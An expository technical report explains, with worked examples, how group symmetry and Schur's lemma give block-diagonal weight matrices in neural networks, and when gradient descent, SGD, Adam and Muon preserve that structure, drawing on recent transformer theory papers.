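# Block-diagonal weight structure in neural networks trained on symmetric tasks

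## Groups, irreducible representations and block-diagonal matrices

A neural network alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and applying a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A task has a symmetry if some transformation of the inputs leaves the correct answers unchanged or changes them in a matching way. For example, mirroring a photograph of a butterfly does not change the species, and renaming the symbols in a puzzle renames them in the solution. When a network is trained on such a task, its weight matrices can have block-diagonal structure, meaning that a change of coordinates puts all the nonzero entries of a matrix in square blocks along the diagonal. Each block acts as a smaller matrix on its own kind of feature (a number the network computes internally), without mixing features of different kinds. A few small matrices are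 easier to read than one large one, which helps researchers work out what the network has learned.

The algebra behind the blocks dates from 1896. According to *Introduction to representation theory* (Etingof, Golberg and colleagues, 2009), Richard Dedekind took the multiplication table of a finite group, replaced each element with a variable, and noticed that the determinant of the resulting matrix factors in a regular way. He could check this in a few cases but could not prove it in general, so he passed the problem on to F. G. Frobenius, who created the representation theory of finite groups to solve it.

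### Swapping two coordinates

The smallest case already has most of the idea in it. Take pairs of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ and let $P$ be the matrix that exchanges them. Suppose a layer has a 2 by 2 weight matrix $W$ such that swapping the inputs swaps the outputs and has no other effect. In symbols, $WP = PW$. Writing both sides out gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix},\qquad WP=\begin{pmatrix} b & a\\ d & c\end{pmatrix},\qquad PW=\begin{pmatrix} c & d\\ a & b\end{pmatrix}.$$

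The two products agree only if $c=b$ and $d=a$, so $W$ must have the form

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Four free numbers have become two. Now apply this matrix to the vector $(1,1)$. The result is $(a+b)$ times the same vector. Apply it to $(1,-1)$ and the result is $(a-b)$ times that vector. So in the coordinates "sum" and "difference", $W$ is diagonal, with entries $a+b$ and $a-b$. (Its determinant is $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, which is Dedekind's factorisation for a group with two elements.)

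*Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) introduces symmetric layers with the same example and generalizes from it. The swap leaves every multiple of $(1,1)$ unchanged and reverses the sign of every multiple of $(1,-1)$. A linear map $W$ that commutes with the swap can scale each of these two lines by its own factor but cannot map anything from one to the other. If $W$ mapped a multiple of $(1,-1)$ to an output with component $s$ along $(1,1)$, swapping the input would reverse its sign and change that component to $-s$, while swapping the output would leave it at $s$. Both must give the same result because $W$ commutes with the swap, so $s=-s$ and therefore $s=0$.

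*Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) applies this argument to full-sized image networks. The symmetry is left-right mirroring, and each layer is designed so that mirroring the image leaves half of its features unchanged and flips the sign of the other half. The weight matrix then has four blocks, and the two that would connect one kind of feature to the other must be zero. The remaining two blocks each have half the width and half the height of the full matrix, so multiplying by both requires half the arithmetic. On ImageNet-1K, a standard image-classification benchmark, these networks matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary ones as the models grew larger. Because the zeros are built into the design, these results don't show whether training would produce them unaided.

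### Groups and their representations

A *group* is a set of transformations that contains "do nothing", an inverse for every member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. The swap and "do nothing" form a group with two members.

A *group representation* is a rule $\rho$ that assigns an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$ to each group element $g$ so that composition becomes matrix multiplication, $\rho(gh)=\rho(g)\rho(h)$. A group has many representations. For example, the swap can act on pairs of numbers as the matrix $P$, on single numbers as multiplication by $-1$ or by $1$, and on the pixels of a photograph as the permutation that mirrors the image. Multiplication by $1$ satisfies the rule even though it leaves every number unchanged. Machine learning uses "representation" in a different sense, for the numbers inside a network, which are features.

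A map $f$ is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly:

$$f(\rho_1(g)\,x)=\rho_2(g)\,f(x)\quad\text{for every } g,$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ describe how the group acts on inputs and on outputs. If the output does not change at all, so that every $\rho_2(g)$ is the identity, the map is invariant. For a square weight matrix $W$ with the same group representation on both sides, the condition reads $W\rho(g)=\rho(g)W$. The *commutant* is the set of all matrices that satisfy it. Sums, multiples and products of such matrices satisfy it too, so the commutant is a linear space, and its dimension is the number of free numbers that an equivariant weight matrix has. For one swapped pair that dimension is 2.

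The lines through $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ were useful because the swap maps each line to itself. A group representation on a nonzero space is an *irrep*, short for irreducible representation, if the space has no smaller subspace, other than the zero vector alone, that every group element maps to itself. Every one-dimensional representation is therefore an irrep. The two-element group has exactly two irreps. The swap leaves every vector the same in one and changes every vector's sign in the other.

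Every representation of a finite group on a real or complex vector space splits completely into irreps. This is Maschke's theorem. To prove it, we average any inner product over the group, which gives an inner product that the group preserves. If the group maps a subspace $U$ to itself and $v$ is perpendicular to $U$, then $\rho(g)v$ is perpendicular to $\rho(g)U$, which is $U$ again. The group therefore also maps the perpendicular complement of $U$ to itself, so the representation splits into one on $U$ and one on its complement. We repeat this on each piece until none can be split further. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, give the same proof for compact groups, which include the continuous group of rotations.

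The same irrep can appear more than once in a representation. Two irreps count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. The number of copies is the irrep's *multiplicity*. The part of the space made up of all copies of one irrep is a *symmetry sector*, which mathematicians call an isotypic component. The group representation determines the sectors uniquely, but a sector with more than one copy can be divided into copies in many ways. For example, if two features both change sign under the swap, so does every linear combination of them, and any two independent combinations can serve as the two copies.

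The *character* of a group representation is the trace of its matrices, $\chi(g)=\operatorname{tr}\rho(g)$. A change of coordinates does not alter a trace, so characters let one count the copies of each irrep without finding the subspaces. For a finite group, the multiplicity of a complex irrep with character $\chi_\lambda$ is the average of $\chi(g)\overline{\chi_\lambda(g)}$ over the group. For example, the swapped pair has character 2 at the identity and 0 at the swap. The "stay the same" irrep has character 1 at both, and the "change sign" irrep has 1 at the identity and $-1$ at the swap. Both averages are $(2+0)/2=1$, so each irrep occurs once.

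### Schur's lemma

An equivariant linear map cannot carry a difference into a sum, which is one case of Schur's lemma. Let $T$ be an equivariant linear map from an irrep $U$ to an irrep $V$.

- $T$ is either zero or invertible. In particular, if $U$ and $V$ are different irreps, $T$ is zero.
- If $U$ and $V$ are the same space with the same group action, and the numbers are complex, then $T$ is a multiple of the identity.

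The vectors that $T$ sends to zero form a subspace of $U$. The group maps this subspace to itself, because $Tu=0$ implies $T\rho_U(g)u=\rho_V(g)Tu=0$. Since $U$ is irreducible, the subspace is either $\{0\}$ or all of $U$. The outputs of $T$ form a subspace of $V$, which the group also maps to itself, because $\rho_V(g)Tu=T\rho_U(g)u$ is again an output. Since $V$ is irreducible, the outputs are either $\{0\}$ or all of $V$. A nonzero $T$ therefore sends only the zero vector to zero and has all of $V$ as its outputs, so it is invertible, and $U$ and $V$ are the same irrep in different coordinates.

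It remains to show that $T$ is a multiple of the identity. Over the complex numbers, $T$ has an eigenvalue $c$. The map $T-cI$ is also equivariant, and it is not invertible because it sends an eigenvector to zero. We have just proved that such a map must be zero, so $T=cI$.

Only that last step depends on whether we work over the real or the complex numbers. A real matrix may have no real eigenvalue, which matters because neural networks use real numbers. The quarter-turn example below shows the consequences.

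### The general form of an equivariant weight matrix

Suppose a layer's feature space contains each irrep $\lambda$ of the group, of dimension $d_\lambda$, with multiplicity $m_\lambda$. We can choose coordinates in which the group acts on every copy of an irrep by the same matrices, and divide the weight matrix $W$ into pieces, one for each pair of a source copy and a target copy. Because the group maps each copy to itself, $W$ is equivariant exactly when every piece is. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant piece is zero between different irreps and a scalar multiple of the identity between two copies of the same irrep.

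Collecting the numbers for one sector gives an $m_\lambda$ by $m_\lambda$ matrix $M_\lambda$, and the whole weight matrix is

$$W=\bigoplus_\lambda M_\lambda\otimes I_{d_\lambda}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the sectors sit as blocks down the diagonal with zeros everywhere else. The tensor product $\otimes I_{d}$ means that each entry of $M$ swells into that entry times a $d$ by $d$ identity matrix. For two copies of a three-dimensional irrep,

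$$M\otimes I_3=\begin{pmatrix} M_{11}I_3 & M_{12}I_3\\ M_{21}I_3 & M_{22}I_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The number of free parameters is the sum of the squared multiplicities, $\sum_\lambda m_\lambda^2$. The dimensions $d_\lambda$ do not enter.

*PolarAdamW* (Zhang, 2026), a study of optimisers, gives an example of the identity factor. Its network processes clouds of points in space, and its features include $m$ arrows with three components each. Rotating the cloud rotates all the arrows together. An unrestricted matrix acting on the arrows has $9m^2$ free entries, while an equivariant one has the form $B\otimes I_3$, with $m^2$ free entries. Each output arrow is then a weighted sum of the input arrows, with the same weights for all three components. For 64 arrows, this reduces the number of free entries from 36,864 to 4,096.

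Zhang notes that the matrices $M_\lambda$ are exactly the trainable degrees of freedom of an equivariant layer. The zeros between sectors and the identity factors are the same for every equivariant matrix on that feature space, while the symmetry places no constraint on $M_\lambda$. So if a weight matrix has this form, the results of training are all in the $M_\lambda$, and finding out what the layer does requires examining them.

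Training can also determine how many copies of each irrep the hidden layers carry, at least in ordinary networks that are not built to be equivariant. Bökman and Kahl found in earlier work that image classifiers often learn more features that stay the same under mirroring than features that change sign. Bökman and colleagues add that networks that describe distinctive points in an image often learn equal numbers of the two kinds.

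We can divide a sector into copies in different ways, and a different choice replaces $M_\lambda$ with $R^{-1}M_\lambda R$ for some invertible matrix $R$. This preserves the eigenvalues but not the individual entries. The number of blocks visible in a plot of the weights also depends on the order of the coordinates. If we list the first components of all the copies together, then all the second components, and so on, the same sector appears as $d_\lambda$ identical copies of $M_\lambda$ down the diagonal, with no visible identity factors.

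### Two pairs that swap together

With a single swapped pair each irrep occurs once, so each $M$ is one number and there is little to see. Take two pairs instead, $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(y_1,y_2)$, and let one swap exchange the members of both pairs at the same moment. A 4 by 4 weight matrix has 16 entries. Divide it into four 2 by 2 pieces, according to which pair each piece reads from and which it writes to. The earlier calculation applies to each piece separately, so each has the form with $a$ on its diagonal and $b$ off it. That leaves 8 free numbers. Here is one such matrix:

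$$W=\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&1&3\\ 1&2&3&1\\ 1&2&4&1\\ 2&1&1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Change coordinates to the two sums, $x_1+x_2$ and $y_1+y_2$, followed by the two differences. In every piece the sum coordinate picks up $a+b$ and the difference coordinate $a-b$, and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&4&0&0\\ 3&5&0&0\\ 0&0&1&-2\\ 0&0&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sectors, "stay the same" and "change sign", each have multiplicity 2 and their own unconstrained 2 by 2 matrix. This gives $2^2+2^2=8$ free parameters, as expected. The matrix for the sums is independent of the matrix for the differences, so training could set one to zero and leave the other unchanged. The sum of $x$ can feed into the sum of $y$, and the difference of $x$ into the difference of $y$, but no weight connects a sum to a difference.

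Characters give the same total without a change of coordinates. The dimension of the commutant is the average of $|\chi(g)|^2$ over the group, for both complex and real irreps, by a theorem that Etingof and colleagues prove. The trace is 4 at the identity and 0 at the swap, so the dimension is $(16+0)/2=8$.

The number of free parameters depends on the group as well as the space, and a larger symmetry group allows fewer. If the two pairs can swap independently, the group has four elements, with traces 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the average squared trace is $(16+4+4+0)/4=6$. The two sums still form a sector of multiplicity 2. The two differences no longer share a sector, because swapping the $x$ pair reverses the sign of one and leaves the other unchanged, so two separate numbers replace the 2 by 2 matrix that mixed them.

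The same method works for larger cases. When the symmetry is the renaming of $n$ items and the features are one number per item, there are two sectors, the average and the deviations from it, each containing one copy of an irrep. *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024), by Sverdlov, Ido Springer and Nadav Dym, also treats features that form an $n$ by $n$ table, with one entry for every ordered pair of items. For four or more items, the table splits into seven irreps, which belong to four sectors with multiplicities 2, 3, 1 and 1. An equivariant matrix on such tables therefore has $4+9+1+1=15$ free numbers, whereas an unrestricted matrix for ten items has 10,000. Earlier derivations of the 15 worked through 15 separate patterns of weight sharing. The irreps must still be found first, which the paper names as the main difficulty of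 the method.

### Quarter-turns and the trouble with real numbers

Let the group consist of the four quarter-turns of the plane, all of them powers of

$$J=\begin{pmatrix} 0&-1\\ 1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A quarter-turn maps no line to itself, since every arrow ends up pointing at right angles to where it started. So the plane, taken with real numbers, is an irrep. If Schur's lemma held here in its complex form, the only matrices commuting with $J$ would be multiples of the identity. But $J$ commutes with itself, and $J$ is not a multiple of the identity. Writing out $WJ=JW$ for a general matrix, as with the swap, leaves

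$$W=\begin{pmatrix} \lambda&-\mu\\ \mu&\lambda\end{pmatrix}=\lambda I+\mu J.$$

These matrices rotate the plane and scale it. Gallev and colleagues find the same commutant for the full group of plane rotations, and point out that such matrices add and multiply exactly as the complex numbers $\lambda+i\mu$ do. The proof fails here because it needs a real eigenvalue and $J$ has none. Over the complex numbers, the plane splits into two complex lines, on which $J$ acts as $i$ and $-i$ and $W$ acts as $\lambda+i\mu$ and $\lambda-i\mu$. Characters can be used to show that the representation is reducible over the complex numbers before finding these lines. The traces of the four group elements are 2, 0, $-2$ and 0, so the average of their squares is $(4+0+4+0)/4=2$, whereas a complex irrep would give 1.

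By a theorem of Frobenius from 1877, the matrices that commute with a real irrep always behave like the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions, a four-dimensional number system in which the order of multiplication matters. These three cases are called real, complex and quaternionic type. The general block form still holds, but each entry of $M_\lambda$ now stands for $c_\lambda$ real numbers, where $c_\lambda$ is 1, 2 or 4 depending on the type, so the parameter count becomes $\sum_\lambda c_\lambda m_\lambda^2$. The entries between sectors are still zero, because the proof of the half of Schur's lemma that makes them zero doesn't need an eigenvalue.

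Many of the symmetries that people study in networks have only real-type irreps, including Zhang's three-dimensional rotations, the permutations of $n$ items and the symmetry groups of regular polygons. Adding a single reflection to the quarter-turns removes the exception, because a matrix $\lambda I+\mu J$ commutes with the reflection that reverses one coordinate only if $\mu=0$. Cyclic symmetries without reflections, such as the shifts that govern addition on a clock face, are the common exception. For these, a 2 by 2 patch of weights that looks like a rotation rather than a multiple of the identity is consistent with the symmetry. An analyst who expected multiples of the identity would wrongly conclude that the network had broken the symmetry. *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (2022) uses a real-number version of the lemma for its layers for this reason.

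### The blocks need the right coordinates

A symmetry that exchanges neurons produces repeated entries in the raw weights but generally no zeros, as in the 4 by 4 example. The zeros appear only after a change of coordinates, $Q^{-1}WQ$, where the columns of $Q$ are grouped by sector. A dense plot of a layer's raw weights is therefore not evidence against block structure.

$Q$ has to come from the group. Finding *some* change of coordinates that makes the matrix block-diagonal is not evidence of symmetry in the task, because any matrix that equals its own transpose becomes fully diagonal in the coordinates of its eigenvectors, even when the task has no symmetry. For the input, $Q$ is easy to find because we know how the transformation acts on the data. For a hidden layer, we have to find out how the features respond when the input is transformed. Bökman and colleagues describe the case of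 mirroring. If mirroring the input multiplies a trained network's features by some matrix $A$, then $A^2=I$, because mirroring twice restores the image. The only possible eigenvalues of $A$ are therefore 1 and $-1$, and its eigenvectors give the columns of $Q$. In a real network, $A$ exists only approximately and has to be estimated.

Schur's lemma applies only to linear maps, so it constrains the weight matrices but not the nonlinear steps between layers. A network whose weight matrices are all perfectly block-diagonal still mixes its sectors in those steps. The usual nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and keeps the rest. Applied to each coordinate separately, ReLU commutes with the swap, yet it sends the pure difference $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, which is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*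 (2024) studies equivariant maps that consist of linear pieces, including ReLU, and finds that Schur's lemma fails for them about as badly as it could. A hierarchy among irreps replaces it. In the swap example, a difference can give rise to a sum, but a sum alone can never give rise to a difference, because an input with two equal coordinates always gives an output with two equal coordinates.

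## Why gradient descent on symmetric data preserves block structure

The mirror-symmetric image networks described above have their zero blocks built in. The weights of an ordinary network can take any values, so if they end up equivariant, training must have preserved or produced that equivariance. Gradient descent preserves it if the initial weights are equivariant, the loss has the symmetry exactly, and each step uses the gradient of that loss rather than an estimate from a sample. Every later weight matrix then lies in the commutant, so it has block structure by Schur's lemma.

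### From a symmetric loss to a symmetric gradient

The loss $L(W)$ is the network's average error over the data. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces $W$ by $W-\eta\nabla L(W)$, where $\nabla L(W)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight and $\eta$ is the step size. We write $g$ for the matrix $\rho(g)$ and assume that each of these matrices is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, as permutations, sign flips and rotations do.

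We start with the loss. Replace $W$ by $gWg^{-1}$ and feed the layer a transformed input $gx$. The output is $gWg^{-1}gx=gWx$, which is the old output, transformed. If the correct answer transforms in the same way, and the error is something like squared distance that $g$ leaves alone, then the new weights make the same error on the transformed example as the old weights made on the original. If the data also contain every transformed example as often as the original, the averages agree:

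$$L(gWg^{-1})=L(W).$$

Now change $W$ by a small amount $\varepsilon H$. To first order the loss changes by $\varepsilon\langle\nabla L(W),H\rangle$, where the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up. By the symmetry, it must change by the same amount if we start from $gWg^{-1}$ and move by $\varepsilon gHg^{-1}$. So

$$\langle\nabla L(W),H\rangle=\langle\nabla L(gWg^{-1}),\,gHg^{-1}\rangle=\langle g^{-1}\nabla L(gWg^{-1})\,g,\,H\rangle,$$

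where the second equality uses the orthogonality of $g$. This holds for every $H$, and therefore

$$\nabla L(gWg^{-1})=g\,\nabla L(W)\,g^{-1}.$$

Finally, suppose that $W$ commutes with the group. Then $gWg^{-1}=W$, and the last equation becomes $\nabla L(W)=g\nabla L(W)g^{-1}$, so the gradient commutes with the group too. The commutant is a linear space, and the next weight matrix is a linear combination of $W$ and $\nabla L(W)$, so it is also in the commutant. By induction, so is every later weight matrix. In sector coordinates, the weights between different sectors and their derivatives are zero, so training can change only the matrices $M_\lambda$.

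This argument relies on $g$ being orthogonal. For a general invertible $g$, the same calculation gives $\nabla L(gWg^{-1})=g^{-\top}\nabla L(W)g^{\top}$, so the gradient commutes with $g^{-\top}$ but not necessarily with $g$. Every representation of a finite group becomes orthogonal in suitable coordinates, but gradient descent takes different steps in those coordinates.

The argument covers only weights that are already in the commutant. It gives no reason for weights outside it to move closer.

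### The swap example, trained by hand

Take a single 2 by 2 matrix $W$ and two training examples: the input $(1,0)$ should give $(2,1)$, and $(0,1)$ should give $(1,2)$. Swapping the coordinates of one example, input and target together, produces the other, so the data have the swap symmetry exactly. For the loss, take half the squared error, summed over both examples. The two inputs are the coordinate directions, so the gradient is simply

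$$\nabla L(W)=W-Y,\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Start from $W=0$, which commutes with everything, and use step size 0.1. The first update gives

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

which in the coordinates "sum" and "difference" is $\operatorname{diag}(0.3,\,0.1)$. The second gives $0.19\,Y$, or $\operatorname{diag}(0.57,\,0.19)$. After $t$ steps the matrix is $(1-0.9^t)\,Y$, which approaches $\operatorname{diag}(3,1)$. At no point does a sum feed into a difference.

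### What the argument has made provable for transformers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this reasoning to transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer processes a list of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each token $v$ receives a weighted average of the contents of the tokens $u$ available to it. The layer computes the weights from the scores $u^\top Wv$, usually with the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. If $g$ is orthogonal, then $(gu)^\top(gWg^{-1})(gv)=u^\top Wv$, so transforming the tokens by $g$ and replacing $W$ by $gWg^{-1}$ leaves every score unchanged, as the symmetry of the loss requires.

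Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, use this to analyse a classification task. The transformer receives $N$ points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$, plus an unlabelled query point, and must output the majority label among the $K$ points nearest to the query. Each token holds a point, a label, and a random tag with a single nonzero entry of $\pm1$. The loss stays the same if we rotate all the points, flip all the labels, or permute the tags' coordinates and flip their signs. From a zero start, these symmetries leave

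$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha I&0&0\\0&\gamma&0\\0&0&\beta I\end{pmatrix}$$

at every step. With ten dimensions and twenty points, three numbers replace 1,024. One of the three, $\gamma$, never leaves zero, because the query has no label for it to multiply. Symmetry permits that weight and the task gives it nothing to do.

With only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ left, Wu and Cao prove that training drives $\alpha$ to infinity, $\beta$ to negative infinity, their ratio $\beta/\alpha$ to $-2$, and the loss to zero. The model picks neighbours one at a time and adds each one's tag to its running answer, so $\beta$ lowers the score of any point it has already used. The limiting ratio gives a penalty of $2\alpha$, which is just enough to push a used point below every unused one because scores from $\alpha$ range from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Wu and Cao also prove that no choice of weights lets the same one-layer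 network answer correctly in a single pass for odd $K$ from 3 to $N-2$.

Rotations leave a richer pattern in an *induction head*, a pair of attention steps that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, train a simplified two-layer transformer on lists of item–label pairs followed by one of the items, whose label it must recall. Each pair has a random position vector. The item carries that vector as it stands, and the label carries it with its two halves exchanged. Any symmetry of the position vectors that the proof uses must therefore respect the exchange, and the weights acting on positions in the first layer take the form

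$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_2I&\alpha_3I\\ \alpha_3I&\alpha_2I\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the swap matrix from the start of the report, with each number replaced by a multiple of the identity matrix. When the weights start at zero and rotations leave the data distribution unchanged, the network's $28D^2$ parameters reduce to 19 for any vector size $D$. For $D=16$, the full count is 7,168.

Of the 19 parameters, only three grow large in training, and together they form the induction head. One of them, $\alpha_3$, makes each label attend to its own item. In sum and difference coordinates it contributes $\alpha_3$ to one sector and $-\alpha_3$ to the other, so the two blocks have opposite signs. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three parameters, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. They prove that the time to form the head in this three-parameter version grows as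 the square of the number of pairs. The proof also assumes that all the input vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular, with length 1) and that the query always matches the last pair. The reduction to 19 parameters needs none of these assumptions.

The relevant symmetry for graph search is relabelling the vertices. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a transformer that explores a directed graph by depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise going back to the vertex it came from. The trainable parameters are four $N$ by $N$ matrices, where $N$ is the number of vertices, and the loss averages over all relabellings of one training graph. A matrix that commutes with every permutation has one value along its diagonal and one value everywhere else, so eight numbers specify four such matrices. Training starts from small nonzero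 matrices of this form.

Those eight numbers give the two sectors described earlier for $n$ interchangeable items. If a matrix has $a$ on its diagonal and $b$ elsewhere, it multiplies the average by $a+(N-1)b$ and the deviations from the average by $a-b$. For one of the matrices that handle going back, Ma and Sojoudi show that $a+(N-1)b$ never changes, while $a-b$ grows logarithmically with training time. Training therefore changes only how that matrix acts on the deviations. The weights that handle moving forward grow twice as fast, so the model chooses an unvisited neighbour whenever one exists. Ma and Sojoudi use these rates to prove that the model learns to search *every* directed graph on $N$ vertices, although it trained on relabellings of just one. They supply proofs written for the proof checker Lean. In their test with 16 vertices, the model chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations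 after enough training.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, train a transformer to recover a hidden vector $w^*$ in $T$ steps from pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=x_i^\top w^*$. They first train it to imitate gradient descent, then train it with only the true $w^*$ as a target. Rotating all the $x_i$ and $w^*$ together leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the blocks that act on these vectors stay multiples of the identity. Flipping the sign of $w^*$ also flips the signs of the labels and all the intermediate answers, so the expected gradient of many other blocks is zero. The weights start at zero except for one multiple of the identity and one constant, and Cai and Cao hold one block at zero throughout training.

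The tokens also carry a marker for the step number, which rotations don't affect. These markers are copies of the irrep in which nothing changes, so symmetry doesn't constrain the weights among them. With 24 steps and vectors of length 16, 698 of the model's 6,728 weights can be nonzero, and 625 of those are in this unconstrained block. The model needs these 625 weights to combine its current answer with earlier ones. Without step markers, the trained model did about as well as gradient descent.

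With the markers, Cai and Cao prove that the model comes close to the heavy-ball method, a faster variant of gradient descent that adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Training includes no heavy-ball examples. The reduction made the proof possible by turning every intermediate answer into a polynomial in one matrix, the sample covariance of the $x_i$, applied to $w^*$. For a relative error of 0.1, the theorem requires a dimension of about $\exp(\ln^4 10)$, more than a trillion, up to a constant factor. Their experiments show the same behaviour in dimensions 12 and 16, far outside the range the proof covers.

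All four papers simplify the transformer so that the group's action is simple. They merge the key and query weight matrices into the single matrix $W$. The three that use rotations also leave out ReLU, which commutes with permutations but not with rotations. Ma and Sojoudi need only permutations, so they can keep ReLU.

### When the data or the batches break the symmetry

Suppose that in the swap example the second target is $(1,\,2.2)$ instead of $(1,2)$. The first update, in sum and difference coordinates, is then

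$$\begin{pmatrix}0.31&-0.01\\-0.01&0.11\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries between the sectors are small because the data are only slightly asymmetric and the problem is linear. With more training, these entries grow to $-0.1$ because the best matrix for these data mixes sums with differences. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify this mixing, and the proof does not bound the amplification.

Finite samples break the symmetry even when the underlying distribution has it. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Take the original data again, but update on one example at a time. After the first example alone, the matrix in sum and difference coordinates is

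$$\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0.15\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

with as much weight between the sectors as within them. Updating on the second example restores $\operatorname{diag}(0.3,\,0.1)$ exactly. For a group this small, we could avoid the excursion by putting both versions of each example in every batch, since averaging a gradient over the whole group projects it onto the commutant.

That remedy is impractical for graph search on 16 vertices, which have about 21 trillion relabellings. Ma and Sojoudi drew 128 random relabellings per step and tracked how far the full matrices deviated from the symmetric form. Early in training, the part outside the commutant reached 70 to 90 per cent of the norm of the two matrices that handle going back. At 90 per cent, only about a fifth of a matrix's squared norm is symmetric. The matrices then moved back towards the symmetric form, and by the end the outside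 part was at most 0.06 per cent. Batches of 512 and 2,048 reduced the deviation only partly, while batches of 8,192 or more kept the outside part below 3 per cent throughout. Cutting the step size tenfold made no difference.

These weights therefore had little block structure early in training, even though the task is exactly symmetric. The gradient argument doesn't explain why the weights later return to block structure, because it applies only to weights inside the commutant. In the swap example, they return because the loss has a single minimum, which is symmetric, and each full step shrinks any unwanted entry by a tenth. The loss for graph search has no such simple shape, and the evidence of a return there is experimental.

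### Which optimisers preserve the blocks

Few people train with plain gradient descent in practice, but the proof carries over to any optimiser for which replacing each past gradient $G$ by $gGg^{-1}$ and the weights $W$ by $gWg^{-1}$ replaces the update $U$ by $gUg^{-1}$. Momentum meets this condition because it adds up past gradients, and weight decay does because it subtracts a multiple of $W$. Clipping the gradient to a maximum overall norm also meets it, since an orthogonal $g$ preserves the norm. Muon, a newer optimiser, meets it too. It replaces the averaged gradient by its nearest orthogonal matrix, so if the averaged gradient has singular value decomposition $A\Sigma B^\top$, the update is proportional to $AB^\top$. Transforming the gradients changes the decomposition to $(gA)\Sigma(gB)^\top$, and $AB^\top$ becomes $(gA)(gB)^\top=gAB^\top g^{-1}$.

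The argument is more delicate for Adam, the most common choice for transformers. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by $-\eta\,m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Permutations and sign flips only reorder the entries of the gradient or change their signs, and the averages transform accordingly, so Adam respects these symmetries. On the swap example, its first step, again of size 0.1, sets all four weights to 0.1, because at the start $m/\sqrt v$ is the sign of the gradient. In sum and difference coordinates, the weight matrix is then $\operatorname{diag}(0.2,\,0)$. The blocks survive, but this step adds nothing to the difference sector, whereas gradient descent added 0.1.

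For a general rotation or reflection, rescaling each entry separately can destroy the blocks. Take the reflection that fixes the direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and reverses the direction perpendicular to it. The matrix

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

commutes with this reflection. If it is the first gradient, Adam moves all four weights by the same amount. But the matrix of ones sends $(0.8,\,0.6)$ to $(1.4,\,1.4)$, which has a component of 1.96 along the fixed direction and 0.28 along the reversed one. One step has mixed the sectors.

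This does not rule out Adam for the three theorems that use rotations. To show that a block is a multiple of the identity, Muşat and colleagues use only two operations. Flipping the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries to zero, and exchanging two coordinates makes the diagonal entries equal. Cai and Cao do the same. Adam's update commutes with both operations, so with exact gradients and the same symmetric start it would also preserve these multiples of the identity. Whether Adam preserves a block form depends on whether sign flips and permutations alone, in the coordinates Adam uses, are enough to force that form, and in the reflection example they are not.

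Sampling noise is a more practical concern. At a weight whose expected gradient is zero, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both consist of noise, so their ratio does not depend on the noise's size. With the usual setting, where $m$ keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step, the weight moves by roughly a quarter of the step size in a random direction. A larger batch reduces the noise but not this movement, as long as the expected gradient stays zero. Plain stochastic gradient descent would take smaller steps at that weight as the batch grew.

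Cai and Cao trained with Adam, batches of 6,144 and small random initial weights, and did not hold any block at zero. The large blocks were the ones the theorem predicts, and those that should be multiples of the identity were approximately diagonal. Because they relaxed several conditions at once, their results can't separate the effects of Adam, sampling and random initialization, but none of these destroyed the pattern at this scale.

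### A start can be too symmetric

Zero is the simplest symmetric initialization, but many networks can't train from it. If a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so when both are zero, neither matrix changes. The same happens in an attention layer with separate key and query matrices. Merging them into one $W$ removes this obstacle, which is partly why the nearest-neighbour and induction-head proofs can start at zero.

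A nonzero start can also have more symmetry than the task. Renumbering the hidden neurons of a layer does not change what the network computes, whatever the data, so the gradient argument also applies to this symmetry. If all the neurons in the layer start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron.

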